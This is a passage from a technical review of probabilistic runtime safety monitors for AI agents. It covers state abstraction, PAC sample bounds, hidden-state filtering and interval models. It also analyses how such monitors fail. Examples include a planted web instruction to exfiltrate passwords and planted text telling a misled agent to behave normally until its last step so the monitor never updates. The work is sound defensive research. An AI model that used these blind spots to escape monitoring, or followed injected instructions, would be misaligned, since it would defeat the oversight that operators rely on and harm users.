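The commit example can show how such an average affects a monitor. Suppose the agent is careless with urgent issues. On each visit to Editing, it makes an unsafe commit 18% of the time if the issue is urgent and 2% of the time if it is not. When it does not make an unsafe commit, it is twice as likely to move to Tested as to stay in Editing. From Tested, it returns to Editing 10% of the time, whether or not the issue is urgent. Half of all visits to Editing occur in runs on urgent issues.

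If the abstraction has no predicate for urgency, it merges the two kinds of visit. The merged probability of an unsafe commit is 10%, and the rest of the table is unchanged.

| Run | Unsafe commit per visit to Editing | True risk from Editing | Risk in the merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not urgent | 2% | 3.3% | 15.6% |
| Urgent | 18% | 26.8% | 15.6% |

As in the original example, at θ = 0.8 the monitor never warns before an unsafe commit, and at θ = 0.9 it warns in every run. But the true probability of staying safe is 73.2% for urgent issues, so at 0.8 the monitor should warn at the start of each of those runs. At 0.9 it also warns in runs with a 96.7% chance of staying safe. No threshold can separate the two kinds of run, because the monitor computes the same probability for both.

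The model predicts that 15.6% of runs will end in an unsafe commit, and over many runs 15.6% do. But the figure is wrong for every individual run, and checking only the total would not reveal this error.

Merging also breaks the Markov property. An agent that has returned to Editing several times without an unsafe commit is probably working on an issue that is not urgent, so its history contains information that its current state does not. The chance of an unsafe commit on the next step is 10.4% on the first visit to Editing and 7.6% after four rounds of tests, but the merged model gives 10% in both cases.

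This failure is hard to detect. The test in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses only one more state of history, and here the chance of an unsafe commit averages 9.3% whether the agent stayed in Editing or came back from Tested. Only the first visit of a run differs, by about one percentage point, and it would take thousands of runs to detect that difference reliably. Yet the risk for urgent issues is eight times as high as for the others.

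More data would not correct the model either. *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) gives a small example of learning from merged states. States 1 and 2 share the abstract state A. The system moves to B with probability 0.6 from state 1 and 0.4 from state 2; otherwise it moves to C. B leads back to state 1 and C to state 2. A run that starts in state 1 has a 60% chance of moving to B the first time it leaves A and a 52% chance the second time, but the second chance is also 60% if the first move led to B. The samples from A therefore depend on each other, whereas the usual accuracy guarantees for learned models assume independent samples.

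Starre and colleagues prove a replacement guarantee that allows for this dependence. The learned probabilities approach an average of the merged states' probabilities, weighted by how often the runs visited each state. In the commit example, a larger log would bring the estimate closer to 15.6%, but no closer to 3.3% or 26.8%. The average is a good substitute for the real states only if they behave alike. For the method they analyse, the possible loss grows with the difference between the merged states and roughly with the square of the number of steps ahead.

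### Why the next tool call is a poor guide to risk

Koohestani and colleagues classify their abstraction as a "model irrelevance" abstraction, which merges states only if they have the same probabilities of leading to each abstract state. The method for building the tree does not enforce this condition. It groups snapshots by what the agent is likely to do next, a criterion Koohestani and colleagues chose because tool calls appear in every log and need no labels.

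Suppose TriCEGAR does record whether an issue is urgent, and the agent has two test tools. The agent runs the quick tests when it has changed one or two files and the full tests when it has changed more. Visits to Editing carry the same risk in both cases. Splitting on the number of files gains 0.9 bits, because it determines which test tool the agent will use if it tests. Splitting on urgency gains only 0.06 bits, because the agent usually tests before committing whether or not the issue is urgent. With a minimum gain of 0.1 bits, the tree would split on the number of files, which has no bearing on risk, and never on urgency.

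The gain can be zero even when the difference in risk is large. Deleting a temporary folder and deleting a user's documents may call the same tool, and separating them does not help a tree that predicts only the tool's name.

The paper's appendix mentions an alternative, labelling each snapshot by whether its run later violated the property. In the example, splitting on urgency would then gain about 0.09 bits and splitting on the number of files would gain nothing, so the tree would correctly split on urgency if the minimum gain was low enough. This requires logs that show which runs ended in a violation, and enough violations to learn from. If violations are rare, a tree can easily fit a coincidence. Koohestani and colleagues warn that their trees can overfit in any case, and suggest limiting the size of the tree and validating it on runs not used to build it.

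Splitting states more finely also leaves fewer samples in each one. The log in the commit example contained 200 steps from Editing, 20 of them unsafe commits. Three more yes-or-no questions could divide these into eight states with 25 steps each. If the true chance of an unsafe commit is 10% in all eight, each state has a 7% chance of containing no unsafe commits, and the chance that at least one state contains none is 45%. TriCEGAR does not smooth its counts, so its model would have no direct step from such a state to an unsafe commit.

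## How many traces ProbGuard's guarantee needs

A monitor estimates its probabilities by counting, so a small log leaves those estimates uncertain. Wang and Wei's guarantee for ProbGuard, their monitor for household robots and self-driving cars, specifies how many traces are enough for a given accuracy. Their experiments used 30 traces for each household task and each driving scenario, far fewer than the guarantee requires.

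### What 30 visits can show

Suppose the logs in the commit example contain only 30 visits to Editing, and 3 of them ended in an unsafe commit. The estimated chance of an unsafe commit is still 10%, and the model still gives a risk of 15.6%. But the 95% confidence interval for the true chance, by the standard Clopper-Pearson method, runs from about 2.1% to 26.5%. Write p for this chance. If the other two steps from Editing keep their 2:1 ratio and the probabilities from Tested are exact, the equations for the risk simplify to:

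E = p / (0.6 + 0.4 × p)

The risk from Editing could therefore be anywhere from about 3.5% to 37.5%, so the probability of remaining safe could be between about 62.5% and 96.5%. Wang and Wei used thresholds θ of 0.7 and 0.9 in their household experiments. At either threshold, these data are not enough to tell whether the monitor should intervene in Editing.

Thirty complete runs would contain about 47 visits to Editing, which narrows the interval a little. Estimates for rarer states would be less precise, because a state that one run in ten reaches would appear in only about three of the 30.

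### From visits to a guarantee

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The guarantee has two settings, an error ε and a failure probability δ:

P( |estimated − true probability of remaining safe| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The outer probability reflects the random variation in which traces are collected. Wang and Wei set ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05. With these values, repeating the whole learning procedure many times would give an estimate within ten percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time.

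They take the required number of visits from an earlier theorem on learning Markov chains. For each state it is:

n ≥ (1.1 × B)² × (2 / ε²) × ln(2 / δ′) × [1/4 − (|1/2 − q| − 2ε/3)²]

Here q is the estimated probability of one step from that state. Everything after the first factor gives the number of visits needed to estimate q itself to within ε. Steps with a probability near one half need the most visits, and steps that almost always or almost never happen need about a quarter as many.

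By the union bound, the chance that at least one state has a misleading sample is at most the sum of the chances for each state. The theorem therefore sets δ′ to δ divided by the number of states, which gives 0.0125 for the four states of the commit example. This division slightly increases the number of visits each state needs, because δ′ appears only inside a logarithm. Requiring every state to reach its quota of visits has a larger effect, because the rarest state then determines how many runs the builder has to collect.

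B, the conditioning number, measures how much small errors in the step probabilities can grow in the total risk. They grow because an agent may pass through the same state many times before the run is decided. In the commit example, the run is undecided as long as the agent is in Editing or Tested. The agent leaves this pair on the next step with probability 0.9 from Tested but only 0.1 from Editing, where its other steps lead back to Editing or on to Tested. B is one divided by the smaller probability, or 10. In general, B is the largest value over all the events one might ask about, and the calculation covers several steps if a single step can't decide the run. The factor 1.1 leaves room for the bias that smoothing adds.

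About 253 visits would be enough to estimate the steps from Editing. Multiplying by (1.1 × 10)² raises this to about 31,000 visits, which takes roughly 20,000 runs. The formula in Wang and Wei's main text gives only 17,000 visits, because it uses the step whose probability is furthest from one half. Their proof correctly uses the step that needs the most visits, since all the estimates have to be accurate.

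The requirement is very conservative for this example. A one-point error in the chance of an unsafe commit changes the risk from Editing by about 1.5 points, while B allows for ten. With 12 unsafe commits in 120 visits, the Clopper-Pearson interval for that chance would be 5.3% to 16.8%. If nothing else is uncertain, the risk would then be between 8.5% and 25.2%, which is within ten points of the estimate. The theorem requires so much more data partly because it covers every property in a large class at once, while a monitor usually checks only one. Interval models avoid some of this excess by carrying such ranges through the whole calculation.

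In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) call the formula for a single probability the "Chen bound" and write that it is unclear how it was derived and whether it is correct. They also found that better statistical methods, combined with knowledge of the model's structure, can reduce the number of samples needed by up to two orders of magnitude.

### The published requirements

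Wang and Wei report these figures for an error of 0.1 and a confidence of 95%:

| Domain | Estimation method | Conditioning number | Traces required | Traces used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | Add-one smoothing | 1 to 481 | 530 to 100,000 | 30 per task |
| Driving | Plain frequencies | 10 million to 100 million with smoothing | 185 to 1,016 | 30 per scenario |

The upper figure for household tasks is hard to reconcile with the formula. A conditioning number of 481 makes the first factor about 280,000, and the remaining factors multiply to at least 46, so every state would need more than 12 million visits. To collect them in 100,000 traces, the robot would have to visit every state well over 100 times in each trace. Either Wang and Wei calculated the range differently, or the worst household model needs many more traces than the table shows.

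In the driving models, the car stays in the same abstract state for more than 99.9% of the control cycles, and moves between states have probabilities below one in 100,000. Small errors in these probabilities can therefore cause large errors in the computed risk. If, in some state, the car has a one-in-a-million chance per cycle of colliding and the same chance of reaching its destination, its risk of colliding before it arrives is 50%. If the chance of a collision is instead estimated at three in a million, the computed risk is 75%. An error of two in a million has produced an error of 25 percentage points, which is 125,000 times as large.

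With a conditioning number of 10 million, the formula requires around 10 quadrillion visits to each state. At ten control cycles per second, this is roughly 30 million years of driving. For driving, Wang and Wei therefore drop smoothing and use plain frequencies, with a different theorem that has no conditioning number.

That theorem needs so few traces because, when the chain is learned from plain frequencies, the risk it gives for the start of a run is exactly the share of logged runs that ended in a violation. Estimating that risk is like taking a poll in which each run is one answer. The lower figure of 185 is the usual sample size for estimating any percentage to within ten points with 95% confidence, since ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) is 184.4 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

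But the poll estimates the probability from the start of the run, while the monitor compares θ with the probability from the current state. If one run in 20 reaches a particular state, only about nine of 185 runs provide evidence about the risk from that state. Rarely reached states are often the ones where a warning matters most.

Even a model that meets the requirement can be off by ten percentage points. If it computes a 0.86 probability of remaining safe and θ is 0.9, the monitor intervenes, even though the true probability could be 0.96. Reducing the error to one percentage point takes about 100 times as many traces, more than 18,000 instead of 185.

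### Steps that the logs do not contain

Suppose that none of the 30 visits to Editing ended in an unsafe commit. An agent that commits untested code on 9.5% of visits would still produce such a log about one time in 20, because 0.905³⁰ is about 0.05. The data are therefore compatible with a total risk of up to 15%, although estimating it from plain frequencies would give zero.

If Editing has four allowed successors, for example because the agent can also hand the issue to a person, add-one smoothing gives a step that never occurred a probability of 1/34, or 2.9%. This estimate depends only on the number of visits and successors, so it would be the same whether the agent commits without testing once in 10,000 visits or in 9.5% of them. It would be almost 300 times too high in the first case and about three times too low in the second.

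The bias also builds up in long runs. If a car has spent 1,000 cycles in a state without a collision, smoothing sets the chance of a collision at about 0.1% per cycle. Over another 1,000 cycles (100 seconds) in that state, the model would predict a 63% chance of a collision.

Smoothing works only if the builder knows which steps are possible. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin that has only ever landed tails. The probability of eventually seeing heads is 1 if heads is possible at all and 0 if it isn't, and no finite run of tails can show which. A guarantee about what eventually happens therefore requires either a list of the possible steps or a known minimum probability for them.

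ProbGuard's builder has to supply this list. In a simulated kitchen, physics limits what can follow what. For an agent with a shell and an internet connection, the builder would have to allow almost everything, so the smoothed model would contain many steps that nobody has observed.

States that never occur in the traces are a further gap. Wang and Wei's learning algorithm builds the model from the states that do occur, so if no trace reaches an unsafe state, the model does not contain one, and smoothing cannot add a step to it. Their text also describes the state space as all combinations of answers to the predicates. That would put the unseen states in the model, but their probabilities would come from smoothing alone. An unvisited state with four allowed successors, for example, would give each a probability of 25%.

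### Errors that remain however many traces there are

The guarantee compares the learned chain with a true chain over the same abstract states. Wang and Wei acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover an inadequate abstraction, such as one that merges urgent and ordinary issues.

The guarantee does not cover drift either, because ProbGuard learns its model before deployment and does not update it while the agent runs. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that after a change of language model, engineers have to estimate such probabilities again from fresh traces. For the coding agent, that could mean another 20,000 runs after every update. ProbGuard also samples its inputs uniformly by default, so if users ask for the riskier tasks more often, the true risk is higher than estimated even though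 the agent has not changed.

The bound also assumes independent samples, and merged states can break that assumption. The effect can be large if the agent's behaviour depends on something that lasts for the whole run, such as the urgency of the issue or an early misunderstanding. Suppose the agent takes a certain step on 18% of visits in half of the runs and on 2% in the other half, and that each run contributes 1,000 visits. Thirty runs then provide 30,000 visits, but they estimate the average rate only about as precisely as 420 independent visits would, so a formula that counts visits would greatly overstate the precision of the monitor's estimate.

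### Remedies for dependent samples

Bensalem and colleagues argue that standard PAC theory does not apply directly to language-model agents because each step depends on the context built up before it. They add that identical instructions can lead to different plans, but this variation alone is not a problem. Runs can vary a lot and still be independent if each starts afresh on a randomly chosen task, so the problem is mainly the dependence between steps within a run.

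One suggested remedy is a martingale bound. It compares each outcome with its probability given everything that came before, and these differences tend to cancel out even when the outcomes depend on each other. The bound therefore applies to the average of those probabilities over the histories in the log, but a monitor needs the probability for the current run, whose history may be quite different.

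Mixing bounds rely on the fact that dependence often fades with time, but applying them requires knowing how quickly. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains*, proved that the number of samples needed to learn a chain from one long run depends on how rare its rarest state is and on its spectral gap, a measure of how quickly its starting state stops affecting later ones. Neither quantity is known in advance. *Minimax estimation of the pseudo-spectral gap of continuous Markov chains* (2026) describes the same difficulty for a family of bounds on dependent data, and extends recent methods that estimate a related quantity from the data. This helps if the data come from a Markov chain, which is in question for abstracted agent traces.

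Conformal methods can avoid the problem of dependence within runs by counting each run as a single sample. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that can use any safety score updated during a run, and that raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. They choose the threshold using runs labelled safe or unsafe. If k of the n safe runs would have set off an alarm, a threshold is acceptable when (k + 1) / (n + 1) is no more than the target false alarm rate. They use the highest acceptable threshold.

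With 30 safe runs and a target of 5%, k has to be 0. So 30 runs are enough for a guarantee, but the guarantee limits only the average rate of false alarms and does not make the score a correct probability. In the commit example, every safe run begins in Editing with an 84.4% probability of remaining safe, so the method would set θ no higher than that. The monitor would meet the guarantee but be useless, because it would never warn before an unsafe commit.

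Schirmer and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their experiments. They kept false alarms below the target on two sets of harmful interactions. They caught nearly all the unsafe cases in one set using a score trained for the task, but fewer than 80% in the other using a general-purpose safety classifier. The method also needs labelled runs that resemble those in deployment, so drift can invalidate it. Bensalem and colleagues mention variants that relax this requirement, and others that predict the time until the first unsafe output. They say nobody has yet extended these variants to runs of varying length in a system with several different layers of checks.

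Anytime-valid inference addresses a different problem, that of people looking at the data repeatedly and stopping when they like the result. Kueffner and colleagues show that this invalidates an ordinary confidence interval. Each interval may have a 95% chance of being right at a sample size fixed in advance, but someone who chooses when to stop has many chances to stop at a wrong one. They found this mistake in most of the earlier work they reviewed on learning decision processes with PAC guarantees. ProbGuard's learning algorithm similarly adds traces one at a time, checks the bound after each and stops as soon as it holds. Its 95% confidence therefore does not follow from a bound for a fixed number of samples.

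A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated probability, so it is safe to stop sampling at any time. Kueffner and colleagues combined these sequences with a more efficient way of sampling, and their implementation therefore needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best tool. But they assume that every visit to a state draws from the same distribution, and that the learner can restart the system and choose its actions, and neither assumption holds for a log of a deployed agent.

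Related methods based on e-processes, running measures of evidence that can be checked at any time, can allow for dependence, but Bensalem and colleagues note that they give wider intervals. In practice, they can also exceed their permitted rate of false alarms. One of the two e-process monitors that Schirmer and colleagues tested did so on one language model, at targets of 5% and 10%. That monitor has to learn a separate statistical model of the score for each step of a run, which may have caused the error.

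### Whether a useful monitor needs the guarantee

Wang and Wei reply that they deliberately chose 30 traces to test whether the monitor gives useful warnings with a realistic amount of data. They did not claim to have certified the learned models. They think the experiments show that the monitor works in practice with far fewer traces than certification requires.

The monitor's warnings can be useful even if its probabilities are wrong, as long as it gives dangerous situations a lower probability of remaining safe than harmless ones. Engineers can check this by counting warnings in runs the model has not seen. This test also covers errors from poorly chosen states and dependent samples, which the PAC guarantee leaves out.

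Wang and Wei present θ as a probability that engineers can interpret directly. But with 30 traces, the true probability behind a computed 70% could easily be 50% or 85%. In one left-turn scenario, they report a collision risk of 47.15% for a slow car with a clear road and 56.78% when another vehicle has priority, and they call such estimates well calibrated. Even if all 30 traces had contributed to each figure, the 95% interval around an estimate of 50% would run from about 31% to 69%. So 30 traces are too few to establish reliably which situation is more dangerous, let alone by how much.

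So at this sample size, θ is better understood as a parameter that engineers tune by trial. Those trials also need data, because a setting that produces no false alarms in 30 safe test runs could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 9.5%.

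## Monitors that allow for hidden states and uncertain probabilities

An agent's log may not include the state that matters most for safety. Suppose the coding agent reads a web page containing an instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger. If the agent follows the instruction, an outsider is directing it, but it may open files and run programs much as before until it reaches the passwords. Wang and Wei define a state as the condition of both the agent and its environment, but their predicates can test only what the monitor observes.

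A monitor can treat a variable missing from the log as a hidden state and keep a belief about it, meaning a probability for each possible value. The monitor then has to update this belief as the agent acts and allow for errors in the probabilities it uses for the update.

### How one observation changes the belief

Suppose the monitor gives a probability of 0.9 that the agent is on task and 0.1 that something it read has misled it. The agent then opens a file unrelated to its task. An agent on task does this with probability 0.05 and a misled agent with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule:

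P(misled | unrelated file) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.05 / 0.095 = 53%

If the agent had opened a relevant file instead, the probability would have fallen to 5.5%.

A hidden Markov model (HMM) extends this calculation to a whole run. It is a Markov chain whose states the monitor cannot observe, together with the probability of each observation in each state. Before each update, the monitor moves its belief one step along the chain. If an agent on task has a 2% chance of becoming misled at each step, the 10% probability that it is misled first rises to 11.8%, and the unrelated file then raises it to 57%. Forward filtering repeats these two operations after every observation.

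The monitor turns a belief into a risk by averaging the risks of the hidden states, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a misled agent has a 40% chance of eventually breaking a safety rule and an agent on task has a 2% chance. If we ignore the 2% chance of becoming misled, the unrelated file lowers the probability of remaining safe from 94.2% to 78%. This is below the threshold of θ = 0.9, so the monitor intervenes.

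For a single observation, the predicate "has the agent opened an unrelated file?" would work as well as a hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM is more useful when there are many weak signals. Ten predicates can produce 1,024 abstract states, each needing its own data, while an HMM with two hidden states needs only 20 observation probabilities for the same ten signals. This reduction assumes that the signals are independent given the hidden state, which may not be true.

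The result also depends on the figure of 0.5, which someone has to estimate from examples of misled agents. If it could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, the probability that the agent is misled lies between 31% and 64%, and the probability of remaining safe lies between 73.7% and 86.3%. At θ = 0.9 the monitor should intervene for any figure in that range, but at θ = 0.8 whether it should intervene depends on the figure.

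### Filtering with a complete model

*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) considers a plane approaching a runway that a maintenance vehicle may cross. The plane's sensor reports the vehicle's position with some error, so the true position is hidden. The paper's monitor needs a complete model of how the plane and vehicle move, how often the sensor is wrong, and how risky each state is. The model is a Markov decision process, so it can leave some choices open, such as what the driver does. The monitor computes the highest risk those choices could produce.

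A model of a language-model agent can naturally leave the injected text unspecified, because an attacker writes it. Suppose the text can tell the agent either to search widely, which leaves the probability of opening an unrelated file at 0.5, as before, or to stay close to its task, which reduces that probability to 0.05. After the agent opens one unrelated file, the chance that it is misled is 53% in the first case and 10% in the second, and the monitor has to keep both beliefs. Each further step can double the number of beliefs. Junges and colleagues show that a monitor can safely discard any belief that is a mixture of others, but they also construct models with 2n + 1 states in which 2ⁿ beliefs remain, which is over a million beliefs for 41 states.

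The monitor also cannot safely ignore unlikely states to reduce computation, because a state with a small probability now may be the only one that fits the next observation.

Their alternative unrolls the model, making one copy for each observation so far. The algorithm sends every path that contradicts an observation back to the start. From each state in the last copy, it adds a step to a "violation" state, with a probability equal to that state's risk. The highest probability of reaching "violation" in the unrolled MDP is the worst-case risk given everything observed. A model checker can compute it in polynomial time, although the unrolled model grows with the length of the run.

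Neither method underestimates the risk if the model is right. Junges and colleagues tested both on eight models of planes and robots with 1,001 to 377,101 states, using 50 random traces per model and allowing one second per observation. Filtering failed on all traces in two of the airport models and finished only one of 50 in a robot model with 2,161 states. But it finished all 50 in the largest model, where the hidden state is another robot's intended direction. Whether filtering finished depended on how many states were still possible after the observations, not on how many the model had in total. Unrolling got through 100 observations in at least 49 of the 50 traces for every model, at an average of 0.14 seconds or less per observation. On the largest airport model, it got through 500 observations in only 11 of 50 traces with an exact solver, but in all 50 with a faster solver.

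### Checking the monitor before it runs

Both of these monitors have to store the model and do calculations during the run. Van der Maas and Junges do the calculations in advance in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025). Their monitor is a finite automaton, which moves between a fixed set of states as observations arrive and raises an alarm in some of them. They also assume a fully known model, an HMM with no open choices.

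In their example, a car on a dry stretch of road next reaches ice with probability 0.9 and slides off the road with probability 0.1. From ice, it returns to dry road with probability 0.5, stays on ice with probability 0.25 and slides off with probability 0.25. A car that has left the road stays off it. The sensor reads "icy" both on ice and off the road.

After the readings "dry, icy", the car is off the road with probability 10%. After another "icy", there are two possibilities:

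still on ice: 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225

off the road: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325

Dividing 0.325 by the total of 0.55 gives a risk of 59%. If the limit is 25% and a run has at most three readings, the correct monitor raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row and at no other time. It only has to store the previous reading.

Finding such a rule for larger models requires an algorithm. Van der Maas and Junges use L*, a standard method for learning automata. L* selects sequences of observations, and forward filtering determines whether each one should raise an alarm. L* builds an automaton from the results, and a verifier searches for a sequence that the automaton classifies wrongly. L* uses any such sequence to correct the automaton, and the process repeats until the verifier finds no more errors.

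The final monitor is correct for every sequence up to a chosen length, but only in the sense that its alarms match the risk calculated from the model. In the icy-road example, when the monitor raises an alarm after two icy readings, the car is still on the road in 41% of cases. Van der Maas and Junges do not count these as false alarms, because the risk was above the limit.

This check is coNP-complete, so no method is known that is efficient in all cases. For the icy road, which has only three states, one of the final checks took less than a second for sequences of up to 10 readings and about 21 minutes for up to 25. RepairAgent makes about 35 tool calls per bug, so verifying a monitor for a whole repair could be impractical even with a tiny model. The check is needed only once, before deployment. Ordinary testing is a weaker substitute. When van der Maas and Junges replaced the verifier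 with tests on up to 100,000 sampled sequences, the resulting monitors missed alarms in 6 of 38 benchmarks.

### Learning the model together with its uncertainty

A monitor for a language-model agent would have to learn its model from a limited number of runs. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) address this problem for other autonomous systems by learning an interval hidden Markov model (HMM), which gives a range for the probability of each step instead of a single figure. The builder still has to list the states and the possible steps between them, for example from the laws of physics. The training runs must also record the hidden states, which is possible in a simulator.

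Skurka and colleagues' monitor takes a range for each unknown probability and computes the highest risk that any probabilities within those ranges would allow. It treats the unknown probabilities as open choices in a Markov decision process, so the unrolling method of Junges and colleagues still applies. If the ranges contain all the true probabilities, the computed risk is never lower than the risk from a monitor that uses the exact probabilities. Skurka and colleagues call a monitor with this property cautious.

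They adapt a method for learning the ranges from Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*. Each range starts almost as wide as possible and has a strength n, which acts like a number of earlier observations. If the system takes a certain step on k of N visits to a state, each end of the range moves as follows:

new end = (n × old end + k) / (n + N)

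Suppose the range for the probability that a misled agent opens an unrelated file starts at 0.01 to 0.99, with n = 15. If misled agents open ten files in the training runs and five are unrelated, the range becomes 0.21 to 0.79, close to the 0.2 to 0.8 in the earlier example. If they open 100 files and 50 are unrelated, the range narrows to between 0.44 and 0.56. After an agent opens one unrelated file, the chance that it is misled is then between 49% and 56%.

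But these ranges have no stated level of confidence. As *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) points out, the learned model is not guaranteed to contain the true one. The width of the range shrinks roughly as 1/N, while the typical sampling error shrinks only as 1/√N, so the range can become too narrow. Suilen and colleagues also offer PAC ranges based on Hoeffding's inequality, which have a stated confidence. The table compares the two when half of the observed files are unrelated and all the data arrive at once. The third column shows how often, over many repeated logs, the updated range would contain a true probability of 0.5.

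| Files observed | Updated range, n = 15 | How often it contains the truth | 95% range from Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 to 0.79 | 100% | 0.07 to 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.44 to 0.56 | 87% | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 36% | 0.46 to 0.54 |

With 1,000 files, the updated range usually misses the true probability, but only by one or two percentage points. These misses are compatible with Skurka and colleagues' proof that the ranges converge to the true probabilities as the number of samples goes to infinity. However, no finite number of runs guarantees that their monitor will be cautious.

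The updated ranges can widen again if new data conflict with them, which is an advantage when the agent changes. Hoeffding's inequality, by contrast, assumes that the probability stays fixed.

To use samples efficiently, Skurka and colleagues compute the lowest and highest risk for each of a set of test traces. When the gap is large for a trace, they restart the simulator from states that fit it and collect more runs. They stop when the average gap falls below a limit, which they set between 0.1 and 10 percentage points. In one robot benchmark, this produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two thirds as many states, but it made little difference in one of the airport benchmarks.

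In tests on models with about 100 to 2,200 states, the monitors almost never underestimated the risk when the builder had listed the right states. A monitor that used single estimated probabilities instead of ranges underestimated the risk for almost half of the traces in one robot benchmark, though usually by a small amount. Its errors were much larger in a model designed to have dangerous regions that runs rarely enter. The estimated probabilities there were far off, but the interval monitor still had wide ranges and it reported a high risk. Using the worst value of every range at once probably helps compensate for ranges that are slightly too narrow.

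The method was less reliable when Skurka and colleagues withheld some of the variables that define the states. In a board game with missing variables, even the interval monitor underestimated the risk for some traces. The convergence proof does not cover states that are merged because variables are missing.

Larger models were also a problem. None of the methods that Skurka and colleagues compared came close to the correct risks for an airport model with 10,760 states. The researchers suspect that they stopped sampling too early and that violations were too rare. Learning a full model with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours. For the robot model with 2,161 states, learning took about two minutes, compared with nine seconds for a monitor with single probabilities, and each risk estimate took 20 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 milliseconds.

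### The cost of caution

With little data, a cautious monitor intervenes too often. In the commit example with 30 visits to Editing, a monitor that uses the upper end of the risk range computes a 62.5% probability of remaining safe, so even at θ = 0.7 it intervenes at the start of every run. If the original estimates were right, 84% of these runs would have ended in a safe commit. With 120 visits, the worst-case probability of remaining safe rises to 74.8%, and the monitor no longer intervenes at the start when θ = 0.7.

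The extra interventions may still be worthwhile. Suppose 1,000 agents each open one file, and 100 of them are misled. On average, 50 misled agents and 45 agents on task open an unrelated file. If the monitor intervenes when the chance of being misled is above 60%, it interrupts none of these 95 agents using the single estimate of 53%, but all of them using the upper figure of 64%. Using the upper figure therefore catches half of the misled agents but also interrupts 45 that were doing their job. That is worthwhile if the intervention is a short question to the user, but probably not if it ends the run.

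Skurka and colleagues report few unnecessary alarms in their smaller benchmarks, but they had a simulator that could produce runs until the ranges were narrow. Their method still needs data. When data are scarce, it gives a wide range of risk instead of a misleadingly precise estimate, and the operator has to decide how many false alarms to accept.

### Who would supply an agent's hidden states

The benchmarks in the three monitoring papers involve planes, robots, cars and a board game, but no language-model agents. Computing time during the run should not be an obstacle for an agent as slow as RepairAgent. Finding training runs that record the hidden state is harder. Simulators provide this for vehicles by recording their true position, but an agent's log does not show whether the agent is misled.

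The Baum-Welch algorithm can fit an HMM to observations alone, but Skurka and colleagues note that its results depend heavily on its starting assumptions. Someone would also have to work out whether any of the states it finds corresponds to being misled.

Researchers can create labels by planting the misleading text themselves. The AgentDojo benchmark does this with 97 user tasks and 35 malicious goals hidden in tool outputs. *The Agent Knew* (2026) uses it to test a readout, a detector that works from a language model's internal states. The readout was trained on a different benchmark to recognise when an agent believes that an action is unauthorised. When set to flag 10% of harmless actions, it flagged only 7% of the tool calls that followed planted text for one model and 9% for another. After an alarm, a monitor using the 10% and 7% rates would therefore lower the probability that the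 agent was misled, from 10% to about 7%.

The agents mistook the planted text for instructions from their user, so they believed they were authorised. This differs from the case where an agent knowingly exceeds its instructions, and a model with one hidden state for both cases would average two opposite patterns. A readout tested on planted goals left out of its training did much better, scoring 0.995 and 0.93 for the two models, where 1 is perfect. Labels from one kind of failure can therefore work well for that kind and fail completely on another. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists an incomplete or wrong set of hidden states as one source of what it calls filtering risk, and notes that all later forecasts depend on the inferred belief.

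Attackers can also change how a misled agent behaves. If the planted text tells the agent to act normally until its last step, the earlier steps provide no evidence, so the monitor's belief doesn't change. Junges and colleagues' method can leave the attacker's choices open, which would give a valid worst-case risk, but that risk could be so high that the monitor intervenes in every run.

*Belief at Risk* (2026) tries to avoid the need for labelled runs by prompting a language model for the probability of each hidden state and using its estimates in place of the unknown observation probabilities. People still choose the list of states in advance. The method can give the estimates less weight to reduce overconfidence, but it also matters whether they already include the prior. Suppose the language model correctly estimates a 53% chance that an agent has been misled, and this estimate already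 accounts for how rare misled agents are. If the monitor gives the estimate full weight and combines it with its own prior of 10%, it counts the rarity twice and arrives at only 11%.

For agents that retrieve documents, *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable* (2026) treats an attacker's intent as a hidden state, but finds exact updates infeasible because the documents, tools and possible attacks create too many states. Its monitor instead keeps a written summary of what it has inferred so far. The summary can include details that a two-state model leaves out, but it does not give a probability that an operator could compare with θ.

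The closest application to language models is *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026), which runs a two-state hidden Markov filter while a model reasons. The filter estimates whether the reasoning will eventually succeed, not whether an agent is safe. Success is much easier to label than safety, because anyone with the right answer can check it. A misled agent may finish its task correctly and leave no sign that it was following someone else's instructions.

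## A guardrail trained to predict risk directly

All the monitors described so far compute risk from an explicit list of states. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, instead train a language model to read a description of the agent's situation and judge whether a proposed action would still leave the agent a way to stay safe. If not, the same model supplies a different action. They presented this guardrail, ReGuard, at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

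Most guardrails for language models can only refuse. Refusal works for a chatbot, but a car moving towards an obstacle will hit it if the agent refuses to steer.

### How the guardrail scores an action

The method comes from control theory and starts from a margin ℓ, the distance to failure. For a car, this is the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for a shopping agent it is the money left in the budget. A negative margin means the agent has failed.

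The value V of a situation z is the smallest margin along the way if the agent makes the best possible choices from then on:

V(z) = max over policies ( min over time ℓ )

If V is negative, nothing the agent does can prevent a failure. The score Q of a single action a combines the margin right after the action with the value of the situation it leads to:
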